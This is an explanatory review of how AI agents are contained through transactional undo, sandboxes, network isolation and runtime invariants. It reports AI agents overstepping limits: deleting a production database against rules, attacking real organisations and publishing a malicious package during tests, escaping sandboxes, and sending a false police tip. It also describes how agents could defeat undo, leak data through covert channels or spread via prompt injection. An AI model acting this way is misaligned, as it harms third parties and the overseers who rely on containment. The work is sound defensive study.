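Suppose an AI travel agent books a flight, a hotel and a car and then emails the customer a confirmation. The software makes the bookings immediately but holds the email. If the flight booking fails, the software cancels the other bookings in reverse order and discards the email.

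The check in stage 3 matters when several agents share resources. Each transaction *T* has a position *e*(*T*) in a common order. Each resource *r*, such as one customer's booking, has a marker called a frontier. The frontier reaches position *e* only when every transaction before *e* that touches *r* has committed or aborted. A transaction can commit only if

frontier(*r*) ≥ *e*(*T*) for every resource *r* that it read or changed.

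Suppose transaction 5 is cancelling a booking while transaction 7 tries to change the address on it. The frontier for that booking can't pass 5 until the cancellation finishes, so transaction 7 waits. The software then compares the booking with the version that transaction 7 read, finds it has changed, and makes the agent's software try again with current information. A company can add its own test at this point, such as a rule about order sizes.

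An abort discards every call still waiting and runs the compensating action for every booking or edit already made. Anything that compensation can't repair goes into a report for a human operator. For example, if a transaction contains two emails and the second fails after the first has gone out, the first stays sent, and no software on the company's side can prevent this.

In the main test, GPT-4.1 attempted 30 retail customer-service tasks while the researchers made each tool call fail with a probability of 30%. With Atomix, the agent completed 57% of tasks without leaving stray or duplicate effects. Restoring a saved checkpoint and replaying the work resulted in 53%, one task fewer. Six other methods, including sagas, resulted in between 0% and 7%.

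A test of irreversible messages showed the difference from checkpoints. In 500 trials, a workflow prepared a message and then had to abandon the transaction, for example because a tool failed or information became outdated. The right outcome was to send nothing.

| Method | Messages wrongly sent, out of 500 |
|---|---|
| No transactions | 500 |
| Saga | 400 |
| Checkpoint and replay | 200 |
| Atomix | 0 |
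| Atomix with the message mislabelled | 300 |

In a matching set of trials where sending was correct, Atomix and all the methods it was compared with delivered all 500 messages. Two older techniques matched Atomix in sending nothing wrongly, but they needed 30 to 50 lines of code for each tool, compared with 17 for Atomix. When four agents worked on the same orders, they made about five conflicting changes per run without coordination and none with Atomix. Locking the whole workflow also prevented conflicts, but made agents wait 112 milliseconds on average. Atomix's bookkeeping takes about 8 microseconds per step, while a typical tool call takes at least 50 milliseconds.

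The researchers wrote their own versions of the competing methods. The faults were random, so the results show how Atomix handles accidental faults, not deliberate attacks. Atomix also doesn't check whether an action makes sense. In one test it committed all 22 invalid transactions, and it rejected them only after the researchers added a rule to check for them. If the purchasing agent orders the wrong paper and every step succeeds, Atomix lets the order go out.

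### Cordon: holding back a whole task

*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) puts the check at the end of a whole task, because a series of harmless-looking steps can produce a harmful result. In the paper's example, an agent investigating a server failure reads logs that contain a secret access key, summarises them and drafts a Slack message to colleagues. Each step is normal, but the message may reveal the key.

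Cordon makes the agent's file changes in shadow state, a private version of the workspace where only the agent sees its edits. Messages and other external actions go into an outbox. Cordon also records which earlier results each step used, so it can trace the Slack message back to the logs even if the summary rewords the secret.

The task can commit only if three conditions hold:

commit(*T*) ⇒ valid(*T*, *C*ₜ) ∧ staged(*E*) ∧ recoverable(*W*, *D*).

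Here *E* stands for the task's external effects, all of which must still be in the outbox. *W* and *D* are its file writes and deletions, which the software must still be able to roll back. *C*ₜ combines what the user currently wants, what the agent has authority to do, and company policy. The validity test checks the whole task against all three. It fails, for instance, if a chain of results leads from a secret to a recipient without permission to see it. Where policy requires human approval, each approval covers one action, one recipient and a limited time.

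On commit, Cordon copies the approved changes to the real workspace and releases the approved messages. On abort, it discards the shadow version and cancels any messages in the outbox. Cordon treats sent messages as irreversible. It records what it sent, where, and on whose authority, so that people can limit the damage. After a crash, it resends a message only if it has evidence that the first attempt failed, which prevents duplicate orders.

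The main evaluation used 45 workflows, each built to end in a harmful effect such as leaking a secret or deleting many files at once. Without protection, all 45 caused the harm. Adapters modelled on nine existing kinds of defence, including permission checks, sandboxes and output filters, stopped 14, detected 5 too late and missed 26. Cordon stopped all 45. However, the evaluation tested each existing kind of defence on only five workflows and never tested them in combination. The workflows also contained the kinds of risk that Cordon's rules address. The results show that checking a whole task can catch harms that checks on single steps miss, but they don't measure how well Cordon would stop harms outside its rules.

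Chen and colleagues tested rollback separately, in 15 trials based on five scripted failures. Cordon discarded the bad changes in about 4 milliseconds, left no differences behind, and let the work resume every time. Restoring files with Git, the version-control tool that most programmers use, typically left 73 differences, and the work never resumed. Adding a clean-up command let the work resume in 12 of the 15 trials, but it failed where the agent had changed file permissions, so an undo that covers most of the state can still leave a system that doesn't work.

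Approving the risky actions raised the average time per task from 25.6 to 31.4 seconds, including the wait for approval. Rejecting them lowered it to 23.6 seconds, because the agent stopped earlier. Every workflow contained a risky action, so these times are weak evidence about routine work. Excluding approvals, Cordon's own processing took 22% to 23% of the running time. On samples from two standard benchmarks, agents completed about as many tasks with Cordon as without it: 90.0% with it and 87.5% without it on one, and 100% in both cases on the other.

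### Who performs the undo

STRATUS, a 2025 system of agents that repair cloud services, uses a separate agent to undo actions. Kang and colleagues describe how STRATUS divides a repair into short transactions and saves a checkpoint for each. The undo agent keeps a stack of the actions taken and reverses them starting with the most recent. STRATUS keeps or reverses a repair based on a single score for the severity of the fault. The design is meant to ensure that no repair leaves the service worse off than before, a property called transactional non-regression.

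This kind of rollback suits cloud repair, where an agent often has to try a fix to find out whether it works. But a severity score based on failed requests, for example, would not detect that a repair had exposed customer data. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a review of the field, recommends such rollback among other practices for agent applications, but notes that the evidence for these practices comes mainly from code repositories and test systems.

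Relying on the agent that caused the damage to repair it is riskier. After Gemini CLI destroyed the files, it kept looking for them in the folder that had never existed, and Vanlightly argues that such an agent may only make things worse. In July 2025, a coding agent from Replit deleted a user's production database and told him that a rollback was impossible. He tried one anyway and recovered his data. An undo should therefore work from records and copies kept outside the model, and a person should be able to start it without the agent's help.

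### How often agents take irreversible actions

In its February 2026 study, Anthropic had Claude examine 998,481 tool calls sampled from customers' use of its models, along with the instructions and conversation around each call. Only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible actions. Claude judged that 80% of the calls came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or required approval, and a person appeared to be involved in some way in 73%.

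The figure for human involvement is probably too high. When Anthropic's staff checked a sample, Claude was nearly always right when it reported no human involvement, but it sometimes reported involvement where there was none. Involvement was also lower for complex tasks (67%) than for the simplest ones (87%). Claude couldn't distinguish real actions from simulated ones, or see safeguards that customers had built elsewhere. Almost half the calls came from software engineering, where agents make long series of file edits, so a much larger share of actions would be irreversible for an agent that writes to customers all day.

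Even if only 0.8% of actions are irreversible, they can account for most of the risk. Suppose all actions are equally likely to go wrong, an ordinary mistake costs $10 to repair, and an irreversible one costs $10,000. The 8 irreversible actions in every 1,000 would then account for 89% of the expected loss (8 × $10,000 = $80,000, against 992 × $10 = $9,920 for the rest). Requiring human approval for irreversible actions is also practical at this rate, since a person would review only one action in 125. Approval works only if the software can identify those actions, and the same command can be reversible in one place and irreversible in another.

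### The PocketOS deletion

The outcome of an incident in April 2026 depended on this difference. PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for bookings, payments and customer records. Its founder, Crane, reports in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that on 24 April an agent, the coding tool Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was working in the company's staging environment, a separate area for testing. When a credential didn't match, the agent decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider.

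The agent needed an access token to do this and found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to manage web domains, but it also allowed the holder to delete production data. With one command, the agent deleted the production database within nine seconds, along with the backups that Railway kept on the same volume. When asked to explain, the agent wrote that it had assumed the deletion would affect only staging. A model's account of its own reasons isn't strong evidence, but nothing suggests an outside attacker. Both Cursor's instructions and the project's own rules prohibited the agent from taking destructive actions without a request.

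The newest backup that Crane could restore was three months old. On Saturday, customers arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct the bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't say whether it could recover the data.

It eventually did. Railway's own account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says that the customer has all its data back and explains which forms of undo existed. Anyone who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but deletions through the API took effect immediately. Railway already knew about this difference. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread on its support forum, an employee explained it to another customer who had lost a volume on 13 April,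 eleven days before the PocketOS deletion.

The agent's token could reach the ordinary backups, because deleting the volume also removed them from view. Railway keeps separate disaster backups at another site in case a data centre fails. Abdelwahab doesn't say which copy the recovery used, but some copy had survived beyond the token's reach. Crane writes that every Railway token had full powers, but Abdelwahab says that narrower ones existed and that the page for creating tokens didn't make the choice clear.

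Railway has since applied the 48-hour delay to deletions made through its programming interface, and it now delays the deletion of backups too. Both changes would have helped PocketOS regardless of why the agent deleted the volume. These delays are still needed with better models. Antipov (2026) reports in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame") that in July the newer Claude Opus 5 mistook a production environment for a test one and destroyed a database. Backups restored only part of the data.

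### When the agent works against the undo

In the PocketOS case, the damage was obvious and the agent did not try to hide it. An adversarial agent could choose actions that the undo mechanism reverses poorly.

An agent could look for effects with the wrong label. People write the labels in Atomix and Cordon, so the agent can't change them, but it can choose a tool that somebody has misclassified. When Mohammadi and colleagues deliberately introduced labeling errors in a further test, 17 of 200 irreversible effects got through. General-purpose tools are especially hard to label. For example, saving a file is normally reversible, but not if another program automatically publishes everything in the folder. The safe default is to treat an unknown effect as irreversible. Cordon comes close to this, since it either blocks tools that can't describe their effects or records them as violations. The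 irreversibility budget depends on similar labels.

Timing offers another opening. If it takes *T*₁ to notice the harm and *T*₂ to respond, a delay window of length *W* helps only when

*T*₁ + *T*₂ < *W*.

A 48-hour window that opens on Friday afternoon closes on Sunday, before most offices reopen. PocketOS's customers noticed their missing bookings by the next morning, but a company might not notice for months that an agent had altered one invoice in a hundred. By then, restoring an old snapshot would also erase months of legitimate work. Longer retention helps, and so does a record of every change, which lets people reverse the bad ones individually.

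Tallam (2026) warns in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* that a series of individually permitted actions can change a business process in a way nobody authorised. The purchasing agent could move one product after another to the same supplier. Each change is easy to reverse, but once the other suppliers have closed their accounts, the company can't easily go back. Cordon checks the combined effect of a task, but it starts a new transaction for each task, so a change spread over fifty tasks goes through fifty separate checks. Reachability-based penalties, which discourage an agent from closing off future options, are meant to address this in the agent's objective.

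The most direct way to defeat undo is to destroy the backups first. To prevent this, a company can hold backups in a separate account, let the agent's systems add new copies but not alter or delete old ones, and delay deletions even for administrators. It also has to keep administrators' credentials away from the agent, since PocketOS's agent found a powerful token without any hostile purpose. The company can check that the copies work by regularly restoring from them.

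These measures don't help once a secret has been disclosed, or when an action bypasses the undo mechanism. PocketOS's agent sent its command straight to the provider, which avoided the 48-hour delay on the website. Cordon would probably have stopped that command, but only because it runs commands without network access unless a tool has declared a need for it.

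## Sandboxes and network isolation

Cordon's rule against undeclared network access is one layer of a sandbox. Coding agents need sandboxes because they run commands with the same permissions as their user, as NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* explains. If the user can read the payroll files, so can the agent, and so can an outsider who manipulates the agent through prompt injection.

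Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* separates how likely a failure is from how much damage it could do, and a sandbox limits the damage. Training and other safeguards have made failures less likely, but the possible damage grows as agents get more access. Anthropic now routinely gives Claude enough access to take down an internal service, which the company would have refused to do a year earlier.

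### What a sandbox bounds

Suppose the purchasing agent writes small programs to compare suppliers' price lists. A sandbox can limit these programs in five ways:

- Files: the programs see only the folders that somebody has attached to the sandbox. A mistaken delete command can erase the price lists but not the accounts.
- Processes: the programs can't stop other programs on the machine or read their memory. Caps on memory and processor time keep a runaway loop from freezing everything else.
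- System calls: a program makes a system call when it asks the kernel, the core of the operating system, to open a file or send data. Linux has more than 300 of these calls, and most programs need only some of them. Blocking the rest leaves fewer places where a bug in the kernel could let a program out.
- Credentials: passwords and access tokens stay outside. Willison (2026), a programmer who tests sandboxes for agents, describes one from the company Deno that gives the code a meaningless placeholder instead of the real key. A proxy, a program that relays network traffic, swaps in the real key only for requests to the approved address. The code can use the key but can't copy it.
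- Network: the programs have no connection at all, or can reach only the addresses on a list that a proxy enforces.

If one layer fails, another can still prevent the harm. PocketOS's agent deleted a production database with a token it had found in an unrelated file. A sandbox without that file, or one with no route to the cloud provider, would have prevented the deletion. But none of these layers checks whether a permitted action makes sense, so an agent that can use the payment key only through a proxy can still place the same order for paper forty times.

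### Containers, gVisor and virtual machines

The main isolation technologies differ in what separates the agent's code from the kernel of the machine it runs on, called the host.

A container is a group of ordinary processes, and the host's kernel limits which files, processes and network connections they can see. All containers on a machine share that kernel. Coding tools on a personal computer often use a lighter sandbox, a set of rules that the operating system applies to one program. According to Willison, Claude Code uses Seatbelt for this on Macs and Bubblewrap on Linux. Both also rely on the host's kernel.

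gVisor, which Google developed, adds a second kernel that runs as an ordinary program. It answers most of the agent's system calls itself and makes only a limited set of calls to the real kernel. Anthropic uses it for the code that Claude runs on Claude.ai.

A virtual machine runs its own full kernel on simulated hardware. Code that takes over that kernel must still break the software that simulates the hardware before it can get out. Ordinary virtual machines simulate displays, sound cards and many other devices, and the code for each may contain a flaw. Small ones, such as those run by Amazon's Firecracker, simulate only a few devices.

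| Technology | What must fail before code gets out | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Container | The host's kernel | Very little |
| gVisor | gVisor's kernel, then the restrictions around it | Slower system calls and file access |
| Small virtual machine | The simulated hardware or the processor's own separation, then any restrictions around them | A separate kernel and memory for each sandbox |

Young, Zhu and colleagues (2019) found in *The True Cost of Containing* that simple system calls took 2.2 times as long in gVisor as in an ordinary container, large downloads 2.8 times as long and opening a file up to 216 times as long. Google has since reworked how gVisor handles files, so the last figure is out of date. Agache and colleagues (2020) reported in *Firecracker* that a small virtual machine starts in about an eighth of a second and adds less than 5 megabytes to the memory used by the system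 inside it. An agent's model often takes seconds to choose the next step, so these delays matter little unless the agent compiles large programs or opens many thousands of files.

An ordinary container may be enough for an agent that is merely mistaken. The agent OpenClaw can run its tools in containers, which are "not a perfect security boundary" but help when the model "does something dumb", according to its documentation, quoted by the security company Sophos. The containers are optional, so they protect only users who turn them on.

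### Lampson's confinement problem

In *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973), the computer scientist Butler Lampson asked how a customer could run someone else's program on private data without it leaking the data to the program's owner. The program could save the data in a file that the owner reads later, or hide the data in the bill it sends for its services. It could also slow the computer down and speed it up in a pattern that the owner can observe while using the same computer. Lampson called this last type a covert channel, because nobody designed it to carry information.

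A program may have a channel to the outside whenever it can change something that someone outside can observe. If the shared thing has *n* distinguishable states and the program can change it *r* times a second, the channel carries at most

*r* × log₂ *n* bits per second.

Suppose a sandboxed program can leak one bit per second by making a shared processor either busy or idle. It could leak a 20-byte password, which has 160 bits, in under three minutes, but two terabytes of model weights would take about 500,000 years. As with a limit on outgoing data, a low rate does little to protect short secrets, which is a good reason to keep credentials out of the sandbox altogether.

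An agent is very unlikely to send data this way by mistake. The threat comes from an adversarial agent or an outsider who controls the agent, and both need someone or something outside the sandbox to receive the signal.

Lampson's strictest rule was that a confined program may not call any other program. He considered this impractical and offered a weaker rule that any program a confined program calls must be either trustworthy or confined too.

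### Services that become part of the boundary

Coding agents constantly need exceptions to a strict ban on network access, because most software depends on packages that other people have published. A company may run a mirror, which keeps copies of approved packages, or a proxy, which fetches them on request, so that the agent doesn't need a direct internet connection. Because the agent can send requests to the proxy and the proxy can reach the internet, a flaw in the proxy can give the agent internet access even if the sandbox itself works perfectly.

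In *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*, the cryptographer Green (2026) writes that OpenAI allowed its agents only one network connection, a package proxy. By late May the agents had got through it to the internet, and they also used it to exchange messages. Agents can communicate even without internet access if their sandboxes share a writable cache. A company can reduce both risks by making the proxy read-only, giving each sandbox its own cache, and patching the proxy as urgently as a public-facing server.

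Any service that passes anything outward should count as network access, including less obvious ones such as DNS, which looks up web addresses. Green writes that in September OpenAI paused training of its latest internal model after an agent reached a remote chatbot.

A list of approved destinations can also let data leak, because it limits where data goes but not who receives it there. Willison notes that Anthropic had overlooked a way for users' data to leak through its own file service, which was an approved destination.

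Willison also gives an example in which nothing went wrong. Claude Fable 5 was supposed to test a new sandbox but couldn't run it inside its own small virtual machine. It wrote a temporary job for GitHub, whose servers could run the sandbox, collected the results and removed the job. Willison called this creative. Because the agent could run code on GitHub's servers, limiting what it could run would have required restrictions there as well as on its own machine.

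### Three ways a sandbox can fail

An agent can get past a sandbox by exploiting a flaw in the barrier or by using an opening that somebody left in it. It can also affect things outside an intact sandbox if a trusted program there acts on something the agent wrote. Stronger isolation technology mainly helps against flaws in the barrier itself.

In published tests, leading models have escaped from ordinary containers with known weaknesses, sometimes by routes the testers had not foreseen and for about a dollar an attempt. Virtual machines can fail too. Schneier (2026), in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, quotes the security firm Trail of Bits on an experiment with GPT 5.6-Cyber, a model specialised in hacking. The tester had expected the model to escape, and its frequent success "removed all doubt". The firm concludes that an off-the-shelf virtual machine can't contain such an agent, because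 the virtual machine has too many features that could be flawed. Even a simulated display adds risk, which is a reason to remove features the agent doesn't need.

*The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 2026), a July report from the company Pillar Security, describes seven ways to get past the limits of four coding tools: Cursor, OpenAI's Codex, and Google's Gemini CLI and Antigravity. Trusted programs caused most of these failures. In four of the seven, the agent put something in the project folder, and a trusted program outside the sandbox later ran code because of it. In another, a privileged background service could do work that the agent was not allowed to do.

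The other two resulted from lists. One tool let a command skip approval because the command's name looked harmless. Another sandbox relied on an incomplete blocklist of dangerous operations.

Vendors fixed five of the seven problems. Google gave the two in Antigravity a lower priority because it considered them hard to exploit. Pillar sells a product that monitors this kind of hand-off, so it has a commercial interest in the finding, but the vendors' fixes and security notices support it. The work shows that these routes existed but doesn't show how often anyone used them.

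The findings matter most for prompt injection. An honest agent rarely writes a file that causes its host to run harmful code, but coding agents routinely read documentation and code from strangers, which can contain instructions to write one. Cohen and colleagues recommend denying everything by default, requiring approval before an agent changes any file that can start a program, and running helper programs under the same limits as the agent. They also recommend recording which files the agent wrote, so that other programs don't treat them as a person's work.

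The same weakness exists outside coding tools. Willison reports that in October 2026 the company Parameter Labs found that a preview inside ChatGPT could get past its sandbox because the trusted page around it accepted content from the preview. A shared link could then expose the private data of whoever opened it. OpenAI fixed the problem and paid a $5,000 reward.

### Anthropic's open test environments

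*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 30 July 2026) describes how Claude broke into the systems of three real organisations during cybersecurity tests. The tests were supposed to have no internet connection, but someone had left access open.

The exercises were capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model has to break into another machine and retrieve hidden text. An outside company, Irregular, had built the environments. Claude's prompt described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. The prompt also set no limits on where Claude could search, and the models ran without the filters that normally block hacking.

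After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. It started on 23 July, stopped all its cybersecurity tests that day, and by the next day had found three incidents in six runs:

- Claude Opus 4.7 had a fictional target with the same name as a real company. In four runs it attacked the real company, and it obtained credentials and access to several hundred rows of customer or other production data. In all four it eventually recognised that the company was real, but it never stopped for that reason.
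- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public site from which most Python software is installed. The package stayed up for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and Claude used credentials from it to get further into that company's systems.
- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it realised that the target was real.

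None of the models had to break a sandbox, and they used only basic methods against the organisations. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had not noticed the intrusions.

Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, which helps explain why nobody noticed earlier. Anthropic generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts after the fact. A reviewer who read a random 1% of these runs would have had about a 6% chance of seeing at least one of the six. Testing the network connection before the first run would have revealed the problem without anyone reading a transcript.

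The review missed a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published on 9 September, explains that the first search relied on an AI agent to find the relevant transcripts, and the agent overlooked some. Staff found the missing transcripts in August while preparing material for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models and was to investigate independently. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the model had accidentally made its own target unreachable and tried to abandon the task, but a fault in the test software prevented it from stopping. It then broke into outside systems.

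Anthropic next searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access and flagged 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

In three of the four incidents, the agent had trouble reaching its assigned target before it attacked a real one. Similarly, in the OpenAI tests, agents looked for forbidden help mostly on tasks that no model had solved. This evidence is only suggestive because there were so few incidents, but it supports checking that a task is possible before giving it to an agent.

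### A configuration error or a misaligned model?

In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than a model failure, because the models had apparently believed that everything was simulated. In September, it wrote that it should not have relied so heavily on the models' stated beliefs. It now attributes the behaviour partly to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and partly to recklessness.

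The evidence is strongest for Mythos 5. Anthropic edited the original transcript to make it clearer that the internet was real, then restarted the model from points within it. The model admitted more often that it might do harm, but carried on much as before and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies of the model that saw the same evidence without the history were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. The research model may have stopped by chance, because it continued the attack in most reruns. Opus 4.7 reacted more to whether the attack was authorised, and went ahead much less often when the transcript contained hints that nobody had authorised it.

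In a simulated version of the PyPI case, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. They always stated first that the environment was simulated, which was true this time, so these rates may not carry over to real systems.

The models were thus partly mistaken and partly reckless, and Anthropic found no sign of goals beyond the assigned task. A working network block would have worked the same way whether a model was mistaken or reckless. Anthropic believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. By contrast, one of its newer monitors, which reads a model's reasoning after the run, would have missed the Mythos 5 case because it also concluded from the reasoning that everything was simulated.

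### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) acknowledges that the tests had largely relied on a single layer of protection, the configuration of the environment. In a security drive that began in April, Anthropic had set its own computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default, but the drive missed evaluations, especially those that outside partners ran.

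Anthropic now asks partners who test unreleased models with reduced safeguards to run tests without internet access by default. The only permitted connection is to the model itself, and the access keys stay outside the sandbox. Someone must verify this setup before every evaluation. Partners should also have the model try to escape under close supervision, with no internet connection and ideally inside a second sandbox. They should also confirm that each task can be solved.

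The prompt has to tell the model which systems it should not access, rather than which ones it cannot access. An instruction such as "You should not access the internet" still applies if somebody has misconfigured the network. "You do not have internet access" would then be false, and would give the model a reason to treat real systems as fake.

For its own tests, Anthropic added a classifier that looks for attempts to escape the sandbox and for unexpected internet access. The classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also moved high-risk tests to stronger isolation. It checked recent internal tests that used its own sandbox software and found no case of a model breaking out. It did find several configuration errors that models had used, but none led to a compromise outside the sandbox.

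### When the agent is allowed online

A sandbox offers much less protection when the agent is deliberately given internet access. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes four kinds of misconduct involving real systems. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form it should not have, reached data that required a token or a fee, and got around limits in its own tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies.

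In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a local police department a tip about a homicide, claiming to recall "someone matching the description in the area," according to *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (IANS, 2026). Anthropic judged that the cases had minimal impact and were much less severe than the earlier break-ins. It informed the agencies and the White House. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company also cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

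A list of approved websites would not have stopped the false tip if the police site had been on it. The industry group CoSAI distinguishes sandboxing, which determines whether an agent can reach a resource, from authorisation, which determines what it may do there. It describes a gym reservation agent with permissions that specified which service it could call, but not whose reservations it could change. A proxy can partly limit what an agent does on a website by letting it read pages but not submit forms, although on some websites a simple page request can also trigger an action.

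### Is sandboxing enough?

Green tries to assess the argument that followed these incidents. One view is that the sandboxes were simply bad. Willison quotes the security researcher Thomas Ptacek, who believes that an openly available model from 2025, with suitable hacking software around it, could have escaped and attacked most networks in the same way as OpenAI's agents. Ptacek thinks the escape surprised people only because they had assumed OpenAI's sandboxes were more secure.

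Green's account of the incident supports this. OpenAI staff saw an agent posting messages in late May but did nothing until early July, when the agents' traffic crashed the proxy. They then rebuilt the server without patching a kernel flaw that had been public for weeks. Anthropic's case is even clearer, since its models found the connection already open.

But two of the best-funded AI companies made these configuration mistakes. A safeguard that works only when configured perfectly will often fail in practice. The Trail of Bits experiment suggests that a standard product can fail even when it is set up properly. Defenders of sandboxing can answer that a standard virtual machine has many unnecessary features, and that a simpler sandbox should be harder to escape. Willison built a very small sandbox for running Python code and reported that GPT-5.5 had so far failed to get out, but this was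 one developer's informal test of a model that is no longer the strongest.

Green raises a different problem, which stronger sandboxes don't solve. Agents in separate sandboxes at OpenAI left each other instructions in a shared package cache, which changed what the recipients did. If personal assistants exchange email, chat messages and documents in the same way, Green argues, they have everything a computer worm needs, because a message can take over an agent and the agent can pass the message on. OpenAI researchers have shown that models will spread self-copying instructions, though Green had not seen a case outside the laboratory.

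Agents with a shared cache were arguably never isolated from each other, and separate caches would have prevented the problem. That is a good solution for training and testing, but it doesn't help with an assistant whose job is to read and send email, because the assistant can't do that job without the shared channel.

A sandbox limits what a hijacked agent can steal or destroy. Johann Rehberger, who studies prompt injection, makes this argument after attacking Claude Code's auto mode, in which a classifier decides whether an action may proceed without asking the user. Rehberger estimated that the attack worked about 80% of the time, Willison reports. In a few runs, Claude detected the harmful program and tried to stop it, but the classifier blocked Claude's attempt. Rehberger recommends running unattended agents in a container, virtual machine or operating-system sandbox, restricting their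 network access, monitoring them and keeping credentials away from them.

Anthropic's position is between these views. It accepts that isolation would have prevented its four incidents, but it considers secure infrastructure only one of several necessary layers and wants Claude to behave well when the others fail. The weakness of relying on behaviour is that Anthropic's newer models still took harmful actions 30% of the time in the simulation.

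Much of the disagreement about sandboxes arises because people have different agents in mind. For a test agent that needs no outside connection, a small, hardened and regularly checked sandbox can provide most of the protection, as long as people also control what happens to the agent's output. For an agent that writes to customers or other agents, the sandbox protects the company's files and passwords but can't prevent harmful messages. Neither arrangement guarantees protection against an agent that can find new flaws in the sandbox.

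### What isolation costs

Sandboxes can make agents more convenient to use. In *Beyond permission prompts*, an engineering post from October 2025, Anthropic reported that sandboxing cut Claude Code's permission requests by 84% in internal use. The agent can run commands freely inside the sandbox and has to ask only before going outside it. The figure doesn't measure prevented harm, but people may well read requests more carefully when there are fewer of them.

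Cutting off the internet takes away more of an agent's usefulness. Pillar Security observes that the access that makes an agent useful, such as the ability to install packages and call outside services, also makes it dangerous when it reads untrusted material. The purchasing agent can't check current prices or place an order without a connection. If it can connect only to a list of approved suppliers, it can do both, but it can't discover a cheaper supplier outside the list.

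A company could divide purchasing between two agents. The first searches the web without access to passwords, internal files or payments. Ordinary software then takes only the product names, prices and quantities from its results and passes them to the second agent, which can place orders with approved suppliers. A malicious web page could still cause the first agent to report a false price, but it would be much harder for the page to send instructions to the second. The drawback is that the second agent never sees other information the first one finds, such as delivery terms or warnings.

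Tests can use saved copies of websites, which protects the real sites but makes the tests less realistic. Anthropic acknowledges this trade-off and allows evaluations that need the live internet. For unreleased models, it will work with the evaluator to determine whether a run that exceeds its permitted scope can be reliably detected and stopped.

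## Runtime checks that stated conditions hold

A sandbox doesn't test whether a permitted action makes sense, so an agent that can reach the payment system can still pay a forged invoice. An invariant, a condition that must stay true at every step, adds such a test, because software outside the model refuses any action that would break it. The purchasing agent might work under two invariants:

- Payments never exceed the value of approved orders.
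- No customer record disappears from the database unless an archive holds a copy.

The software can test the first condition before a payment is made. Suppose a manager has approved €3,000 for paper, the company has already paid €1,800 of it, and the agent wants to pay an invoice for €1,500. That would bring the total to €3,300, so the software refuses the payment. The result is the same whether the agent misread the invoice, a fraudster forged it, or the agent is trying to move money out of the company.

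The second condition is easier to test afterwards, because the text of a database command may not reveal how many records it will delete. The software runs the command provisionally and compares the records before (*R*) and after (*R*′) with the archive (*A*). The condition holds if

*R* ⊆ *R*′ ∪ *A*,

meaning that every old record is still in the database or in the archive. If one is in neither, the database discards the change. A check after the action works only for effects that the software can hold back or undo, so it would come too late for an email.

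A refused action has no effect. The agent receives a message naming the condition it would have broken, and can try something else, such as archiving the records first. *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (Sterling, 2026) describes a design in which agents only propose changes. A central component checks each proposal and logs every refusal, along with the condition that the proposal would have broken. Because this component can see the whole system, it can enforce conditions that several agents share, such as a joint budget.

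If an invariant holds at the start and every permitted action preserves it, it holds for as long as the system runs. This guarantee requires complete mediation, meaning that every action is checked, and the checks must use the true state of the system. PocketOS's agent assumed that its command would affect only a test environment, and a check that relied on the agent's description would have had the same error.

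*Sovereign Agentic Loops* (He and Yu, 2026) has the model submit a justification with each proposed action, and checks the action against the real state of the system. In tests on cloud infrastructure, the policy checks stopped 93% of unsafe proposals. A second check, which compares the action with its justification and with what the model could see, stopped the other 7%. The median delay was 12.4 milliseconds. The second check is probably weaker against an adversarial agent, which can write a justification to fit the action.

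### What a monitor can enforce

In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), the computer scientist Fred Schneider worked out which rules a monitor can enforce if it watches one run of a program and can only halt it. Such a monitor knows the steps so far, but not the future steps or what the program would have done in other circumstances. It can therefore enforce a rule only if every violation becomes certain at some definite step. If σ is a run and σ[..*i*] is its first *i* steps, this means:

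σ breaks the rule ⇒ for some *i*, every run that begins with σ[..*i*] breaks the rule.

Computer scientists call such rules safety properties, and often summarise them as "nothing bad ever happens". Both of the purchasing agent's invariants qualify, because an excessive payment or a lost record is a violation whatever happens next. A monitor cannot enforce every safety property in practice, because it must be able to compute the test and block the offending step.

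"The agent eventually pays every approved invoice" is a different kind of rule, called a liveness property. No finite run can violate it, because the agent could still pay later. Adding a deadline lets a monitor detect a violation, but halting the agent after it misses the deadline doesn't get the invoice paid. A monitor can satisfy most safety properties by refusing every action, so a company has to measure separately whether the agent still completes its work.

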